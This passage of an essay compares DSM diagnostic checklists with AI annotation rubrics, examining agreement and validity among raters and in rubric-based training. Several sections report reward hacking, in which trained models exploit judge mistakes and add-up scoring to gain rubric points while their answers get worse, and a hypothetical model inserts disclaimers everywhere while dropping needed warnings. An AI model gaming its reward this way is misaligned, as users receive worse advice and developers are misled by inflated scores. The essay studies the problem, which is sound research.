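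In preference annotation, a strict rater applies the same standard to both answers, so strictness alone doesn't change which one scores higher. But Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a 2 for boundaries, and scores that are nearly all the same can't help a reward model learn which answers are better.

### Did they disagree on principle?

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer could drive people away. Rater C emphasised culture and context, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that the answer suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

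Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies, each coherent and defensible, and that an average of their scores represents nobody's view. They doubt that more calibration would have helped, because if long discussions had led the three to agree, their scores might have reflected conformity instead of independent judgment.

The interviews make this plausible for boundaries, but the rubric probably caused some of the disagreement. Its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer", so Rater C may have been following the text. The description also mentions straying into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer with no disclaimer that stays within its role and recommends a doctor fits part of level 2 and part of level 4, and the rubric doesn't specify which part should decide the score. Psychiatrists with identical views on AI and therapy could still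 have scored such an answer differently.

The harm scores also fit poorly with the description of Rater C as consistently strict. Jafari and colleagues read a high score as more harm, and conclude that Rater C saw the answers as more dangerous and less adequate than the other two raters did. But on the scale in the paper's appendix, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. If the psychiatrists used that scale, Rater C considered the answers safer than the other two did, and was strict mainly about disclaimers and empathy.

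With only three raters, the study also can't separate a rater's philosophy from personal habits. None of them scored the same answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each rater was. There was only one calibration session, so the study can't rule out that a second would have worked.

Adding one rule could probably have produced near-perfect agreement about disclaimers. Almost every answer would have failed under Rater C's rule, while most would have passed under Rater A's. The psychiatrists could have applied either rule consistently, so their agreement wouldn't have shown which rule was better for a suicidal user. But Jafari and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their rubric failed to produce agreement, so their results can't show that agreement reduced validity.

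Raters can agree about matters of tone when the question is narrow enough. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an AI answer violated one of nine written requirements. For the requirement on flattery, they had to decide whether praise went beyond what the user's message warranted, and they agreed on 18 of 20 answers. The sample is small, and 90% agreement is less impressive if few of the answers were flattering. Three AI judges given the same text agreed with the people much less often, so the people may have relied partly on a shared sense of what flattery is as well as on the requirement's wording.

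### Consistent answers, doubtful preferences

Even if raters agree, they may not be reporting a preference about what the developer wants to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues base this argument on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. That research has found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, form opinions on the spot that are influenced by the wording, and interpret the same question differently.

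To see whether this happens with AI, the researchers looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the same person's scores for near-duplicates differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 pairs, though some of those requests did differ in how harmful they were. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a differently worded request for much the same help at 0.

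Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. This classification depends on judging which content people could have stable opinions about, so the exact proportions are only rough guides. The cases were also selected for their inconsistency, and the researchers accept that many people have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

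Close calls are harder to rate consistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how AI models should use what they remember about a person, had ten people repeat their choices between pairs of answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They were especially likely to change choices they had first marked as only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on choices marked "much better". This made the test more consistent but left out the close calls, much as the St. Louis psychiatrists had declined to diagnose patients who didn't clearly fit a category.

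A guideline could reduce some of these inconsistencies, since detailed instructions can raise agreement. But Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and practical to a third. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass any test of consistency. If the guideline defined "helpful" that way, raters would agree more often, but the reward model would learn nothing about emotional support or practical advice.

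Choosing raters for their consistency can also change the labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistent raters bias the labels towards permissiveness.

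Another possible explanation is that a filter for consistency would tend to keep people who score almost every request near 100 and remove those who use the whole scale. People who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent by 15 points, however poor their judgment. Consistency alone doesn't show whether the stricter labels are better or worse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

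### Checking features or judging the whole

As with DSM-III, a direct test of whether a rulebook increases reliability but reduces validity would compare judgments of the same cases with and without it, measuring both how well raters agree with each other and how well their judgments match an independent standard. There is little evidence of this kind. Several studies have tested one or the other, but none of those discussed here measured both.

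An early example used photos and online comments instead of AI answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of online workers marked which features were present in each photo or comment, without knowing the rule. If a worker marked any of them, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 workers from each group assessed each item.

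Answers from workers who checked features produced more violations, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

Combining three features can create some false violations. If a worker wrongly marks each feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items will get at least one mark. But this can't fully explain the difference, because workers who judged violations directly were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Telling the feature-checkers about the setting didn't remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when deciding whether someone broke a rule, perhaps because a false accusation seems worse than a false description.

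The difference carried over to models trained on the labels. Those trained on feature checks flagged too many items as violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as if the researchers had added errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels. Accuracy here meant matching what people decided when they judged violations directly. That is a reasonable standard for a system meant to reproduce their judgment, but the comparison doesn't show that the feature-checkers agreed with each other more.

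*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall and item-by-item scores for AI answers. It used existing ratings from three experts, who had scored how well 250 answers followed instructions, once on an overall scale from 1 to 5 and once by answering yes or no to a list of specific questions. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.53 to 0.55. Ignoring ties, this means the two methods put roughly 77% of pairs of answers in the same order.

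One likely reason is that the item-by-item score was the share of yes answers, so a trivial instruction counted as much as an essential one. Random errors in either score would also lower the correlation, so the difference isn't all due to the checklist.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of rating answers to 30 legal tasks. Fifty-one practising lawyers either scored the answers with detailed rubrics written by legal experts or chose the better of two. The researchers tried to create a standard for checking both methods by prompting a model to write the answers at three levels of quality.

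Lawyers who compared two answers picked the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put the answers in the intended order 54.2% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers pooled all the judgments on each task, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Pooling makes the difference look larger because the lawyers' random errors cancel out, while any fault in the rubric remains.

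In the 206 cases where more than one lawyer scored the same answer by rubric, their agreement was 0.442, or "moderate". So these lawyers agreed to some extent on scores that were a poor measure of the intended quality. But only three of the comparisons included such cases, so Yang and colleagues couldn't test whether the rubric had made the lawyers agree more.

The intended order was also a questionable standard, because the better answers were nearly always longer. A rater who always chose the longer answer would have matched that order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues then generated long versions of the weaker answers and asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' original success beyond chance was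 associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, because a thorough legal analysis takes more words, but the study can't separate thoroughness from padding.

Rubrics can fit people's overall judgments better if researchers build them from those judgments. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers used these choices to train a model that writes a rubric for each question. Its rubrics predicted preferences outside the training data with 65.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so they captured much of what the experts could agree on. This is encouraging for rubrics that developers test against people's choices, but it doesn't apply to rules written without such a test.

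### Training a model on a checklist

A rubric that ranks existing answers reasonably well may stop working once a developer trains a model to satisfy it. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks the model's answer against each rubric item, and the reward is usually the points earned divided by the points available.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models this way on medical and scientific questions. They distinguish mistakes by the judge from faults in the rubric. With a weak judge, the models learned to exploit its mistakes. A panel of three stronger AI models unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited medical rubric items early in training and 65% by the end. In a typical mistake, the judge awarded the point when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement.

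A stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on about 92% of items, greatly reduced this problem, but the answers still seemed to get worse overall. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

This resembles what critics say happened in psychiatry, because the judges agreed closely about items that missed part of what makes an answer good. However, all the judges were AI models, and those working without the rubric could have had their own biases. The decline also appeared only after training, so it doesn't show that the rubric was a poor guide to the original answers.

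*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes a similar decline to adding up points. When the researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics, its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the advice to seek care.

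When points are simply added up, a model can make up for missing the most important decision by earning easy points elsewhere. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers. Naming a specific medical item without discussing it raised the average reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9. Cutting answer length by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, so long answers were not the main cause.

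The physicians' criteria are also a checklist, so this result partly reflects a disagreement between two rulebooks. The researchers therefore also had two AI judges compare the answers without a rubric. For medical questions, one judge preferred the untrained model 66% of the time and the other 94%. For writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. For science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so at least one was a poor guide to quality. Training on a checklist doesn't always make answers worse, and AI judges can't always establish whether it has.

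The researchers then grouped the medical items so that a model earned credit only if it met every item in a group, and added conditions that cancelled the credit, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 36.8, and the rubric score also rose, to 35.0. Regrouping the original items alone, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. How a developer combines the items can matter as much as their content, though the best version still scored well below the untrained model's 54.1 on the physicians' criteria.

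## How far does the psychiatric case apply to AI preference annotation?

Developers who write rubrics and psychiatrists who wrote checklists both wanted different people to judge the same case in the same way. Their situations compare as follows:

| | Psychiatric diagnosis | Preference annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Case judged | A patient, usually in an interview | One or two AI answers, usually as text |
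| Rulebook | DSM or ICD criteria | Annotation guideline or rubric |
| Rater | A clinician | A paid annotator, an outside expert or another AI model |
| Rulebook's owner | A professional association or the World Health Organization | Usually the company or research team that trains the model |
| Outside evidence | Family history, course of illness, response to treatment | What happens to people who use the answers |
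| Use of the label | Treatment, insurance, research | Training and testing models |

AI researchers have made parts of this comparison. Jafari and colleagues cite the DSM-5 field trials as a reason not to expect much agreement about AI answers. If clinicians often disagree after meeting a patient, they will probably also disagree about an isolated piece of text.

That argument concerns only reliability. Rhodes (2026) also addresses validity in *Not Self-Decidable*, claiming that more specific criteria produced agreement without validity in psychiatry, and that AI models used as raters show the same pattern. Four models judged whether a simple procedure could settle each condition in a set of regulations, or whether it needed judgment. With more detailed instructions, they became unanimous about 71 conditions they had disputed. These new verdicts matched the reference labels 57.7% of the time,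 compared with 88.8% for conditions on which the models had been unanimous without the extra instructions.

Both halves of Rhodes's claim are too strong. For psychiatry, Rhodes cites the report on the DSM-5 trials, which measured only agreement. The 71 conditions were hard ones, on which the models' majority vote had previously been right 49.3% of the time, so the detailed instructions may have made the models slightly more accurate as well as more unanimous. The experiment does suggest that unanimity is a worse guide to accuracy when detailed instructions produce it, though an AI model also supplied the reference labels. The other parallels in the table are inferences from how the two systems work.

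### What the two cases share

A developer can measure agreement in an afternoon by giving two annotators the same 200 pairs of answers and comparing their choices. To find out whether the preferred answers are better, someone has to follow up with the people who relied on them or find an independent way to judge quality. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (August 2026) reviewed 132 papers and interviewed 10 practitioners, and they describe how people reduce annotation quality to agreement.

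Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement between annotators. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 in the group that gave personal opinions, 0.15 in the group with a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group with detailed guidelines. This is clearer evidence that rules produce agreement than the DSM-III field trials provided, because those trials had no comparison group. But the researchers didn't test the labels against an outside standard, so the experiment doesn't show how the guidelines affected validity.

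Rule-writers in both fields have favoured features that are easy to see. DSM-III's criteria for schizophrenia relied mostly on hallucinations and delusions. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90.2% of the points were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% were for avoiding errors and other faults. In HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that experts can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than every way an answer might mislead. During training, their model's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on items about including something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on items about avoiding faults.

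People who use labels later may also forget how the labels were made, much as psychiatrists came to treat the DSM's criteria as the disorders themselves. Developers have trained more than 200 models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, part of which is called "harmless". To create that part, workers compared two answers and picked the more harmful one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined about 4,200 conversations with the answers that workers had judged less harmful. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning the model had refused or explained the danger. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to answer properly, for example by producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

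Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left harm undefined, so a rulebook did not cause this problem. It arose because they asked workers which answer was worse and then treated the other one as harmless. A clear definition and an option to reject both answers might have prevented the confusion, so explicit rules can also protect against reification.

### When the developer sets the target

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two purposes for collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, researchers want to learn what people think, so they ask annotators to use their own judgment. In prescriptive annotation, researchers want every annotator to apply the one policy set out in the guideline. Suppose a company decides that its chatbot must never reveal a private person's home address. An annotator who marks down an answer that does so is right, because the company has decided what counts as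 a violation. With a policy like this, agreement is fairly good evidence that the labels are valid, and disagreement suggests that someone misapplied the guideline or that its wording is unclear.

A committee of psychiatrists can decide that a diagnosis of depression requires five symptoms, but its decision can't make people with five symptoms share an illness or respond to a drug. Developers are better off when they are entitled to set a policy, because following that policy is then part of what makes a label valid.

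The rule may still fail to express what the developer wanted. If the purpose is to protect people from stalkers, a rule about home addresses will miss an answer that reveals where someone parks every morning. A developer also can't decide by definition what other people prefer. If it presents its labels as evidence of what users want, that claim could be false, and high agreement among annotators may even be a bad sign. If Röttger and colleagues had wanted to know how much opinions about hate speech vary, a kappa of 0.78 would have meant that their guidelines had hidden the variation.

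Some preference judgments may have no underlying fact for a rater to get wrong. Researchers found the genetic cause of Rett syndrome and may yet find causes for other disorders in the DSM, but no similar discovery could settle whether a grieving user should get a blunt answer or a gentle one. In such cases developers can't misidentify a hidden condition, but they also can't count on later research to correct the guideline. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that some raters have no settled preference to report.

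Many questions about AI answers are factual, though. Whether a drug dose is safe, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone prefers. If a guideline combines safety and tone in a single score, it mixes factual judgments, which raters can get wrong, with matters of preference, on which they can only differ.

### What training and revision change

Training creates a danger with no close match in psychiatry. Patients don't usually develop symptoms to fit a checklist, although a clinician may sometimes adjust a diagnosis to get an insurer to pay. Training a model to score well under an annotation rule favours any answer that satisfies the rule, including answers that defeat its purpose. A rule that works for 95% of ordinary answers can therefore do a lot of harm if the model learns to produce answers like the other 5%.

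Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, and it gained rubric points in this way while its answers seemed to get worse overall. So a flawed guideline can do more damage than a flawed diagnostic checklist that nobody is trying to exploit.

AI developers can correct mistakes faster than psychiatry can. The last major update to the DSM was in 2013, with a revision in 2022, according to Psychiatric Times' *Envisioning a New Diagnostic Manual* (2026). The American Psychiatric Association plans to update the next DSM every year, but a company can rewrite its own guideline in weeks. OpenAI, for example, calls its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, a "living document". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that removed guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

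But fast revision corrects only the errors that developers notice. If they revise a guideline only when annotators disagree, they will find unclear rules but miss clear rules that are wrong. Over many rounds, they might replace difficult judgments with easy ones without meaning to. Each revision also leaves them with labels made under the old rule, and a reward model trained on old and new labels together would learn a mixture of two policies.

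### A rule about disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025, and recommends making them compulsory. Suppose a developer who wants safe and useful medical advice adds a guideline item requiring each answer to state that it comes from an AI and not a doctor. Annotators can check this in seconds, and their kappa will be close to 1.

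Suppose the man who is worried about his drinking gets two answers. The first opens with the disclaimer and suggests that he try to cut down. The second has no disclaimer, but it warns that stopping suddenly can be dangerous for heavy drinkers, advises him to see a doctor first, and gives him a plan for recording his drinks. Every annotator will pass the first answer on this item and fail the second, even though the second is more useful.

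Real answers often recommend professional help without a disclaimer. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) covers 35,055 answers that 41 models gave to mental health questions. An AI judge found that 85% recommended consulting a professional, while 11% included a disclaimer that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. At least 74% therefore made the recommendation without the disclaimer. One model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers, so it would score well on the developer's item whatever else it advised.

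Training could make the problem worse. Suppose the disclaimer item makes up half of the developer's safety score, and the other half depends on whether the answer contains the right warning. At first, 11% of answers have the disclaimer and 60% have the warning, for a score of 35.5%. Adding one fixed sentence is much easier for the model than learning which danger matters in each case. If the model learns to put the disclaimer in every answer but includes the warning in only 50%, the score more than doubles to 75%, even though fewer users get the warning they need.

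The developer could instead reward answers that recommend a professional, which is closer to its aim. But *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy such an item with boilerplate too. The recommendation also doesn't suit every user. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to clinicians about the same cases. If the rule applied to everyone, annotators would mark down an answer to a psychiatrist for leaving out the recommendation.

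A disclaimer might still be worth having if it made people more careful. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, had 115 people read 15 invented chatbot conversations and found that disclaimers had mixed effects on whether participants would seek a second opinion. The study can't establish whether disclaimers make people more careful, because their wording varied and the researchers did not vary them independently of accuracy and tone.

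Checking for the disclaimer would be a valid item if the developer's policy were that users must always know they are talking to an AI. The developer goes wrong only when it counts the disclaimer as evidence that the advice is safe.

### Checks from outside the guideline

Robins and Guze wanted to test diagnoses against evidence from outside the symptom list, and developers could similarly test a sample of their labels. The most direct evidence is what happens to users later. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people who rate an answer immediately are predicting how useful it will be, and may be wrong. It proposes having a model simulate the likely consequences and showing these to people before they rate the answer.

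Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, show that a model can perform well alone but be much less useful to people. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Three AI models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people who used those models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and did worse than people who used their usual sources. Some of the people using the models left out important symptoms, and others ignored correct suggestions.

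The models are now old, so current ones may do better. Still, someone who rated only the text of the answers would have missed part of the problem. Tests with simulated users also predicted the results poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about simulated consequences.

Outcomes can fail to show improvements too. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 health workers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an AI assistant. Experts rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of workers with the assistant more highly, but treatment failed for about 2% of patients in both groups. Either the better-rated care made little difference to patients, or the trial was too small to detect the difference. The researchers mention simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events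 such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. Outcomes also depend on things besides the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief may lose because the facts of the case are bad.

A cheaper check is to collect the same judgments by another method. Yang and colleagues found a large difference between rubric scores and direct choices between answers, which suggested that something was wrong. When they then examined each rubric item, two answers of different intended quality got the same score about three-quarters of the time, so many items did little to separate better answers from worse ones. Comparing two methods doesn't show which one is at fault, and it can miss a bias they share, since a lawyer who is impressed by long answers may favour them under both.

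Developers can test for that bias directly by padding an answer without adding information, or making its tone more confident, and checking whether annotators change their choices. This resembles a test of discriminant validity, except that style should sometimes affect the choice, since a warm tone may be part of a good answer to someone in distress. The test finds only biases that developers have thought of.

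Asking annotators to repeat some of their choices a few days later, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can also show whether their preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend varying the order and wording as well, because people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". But annotators can consistently prefer the wrong answer, and a change of mind isn't always an error, since they may have learned in the meantime that an answer was false.

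The disclaimer item would pass some of these tests. Annotators would judge it the same way a month later, and a one-sentence disclaimer barely changes an answer's length. The developer would probably discover the problem only by asking people who had never seen the guideline to compare the answers, or by finding out what users did next.

### Models that learn from diagnoses

Van Oosterzee (2024) writes about AI models trained on DSM labels, a case that involves both psychiatry's problem and the AI developer's. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect depression from recorded speech, using clinicians' DSM diagnoses as the answer key. If those diagnoses have a reliability of 0.28, as in the DSM-5 trials, the square-root rule limits the model's correlation with them to about 0.53. The developer might then pay for structured interviews to make the diagnoses more consistent. If reliability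 rose to 0.70, the limit would rise to about 0.84, and the model could look much more accurate.

But the model could reach that limit and still reproduce every error in the criteria. If DSM-5's criteria lead clinicians to diagnose depression in people with normal grief, the model will learn to do the same, and testing it against other DSM diagnoses won't reveal the mistake. A doctor who sees "depression, 92% likely" on a screen may think the model has detected an illness, when it has only predicted what a clinician using the DSM would diagnose.

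The developer would learn more by testing whether the model predicts recovery or response to treatment better than the DSM diagnosis does. If the diagnoses are noisy, the model might do better simply because training averages out individual clinicians' mistakes. If it still did better than a diagnosis that several clinicians had reached independently, the developer would have reason to suspect that the criteria leave out something important.
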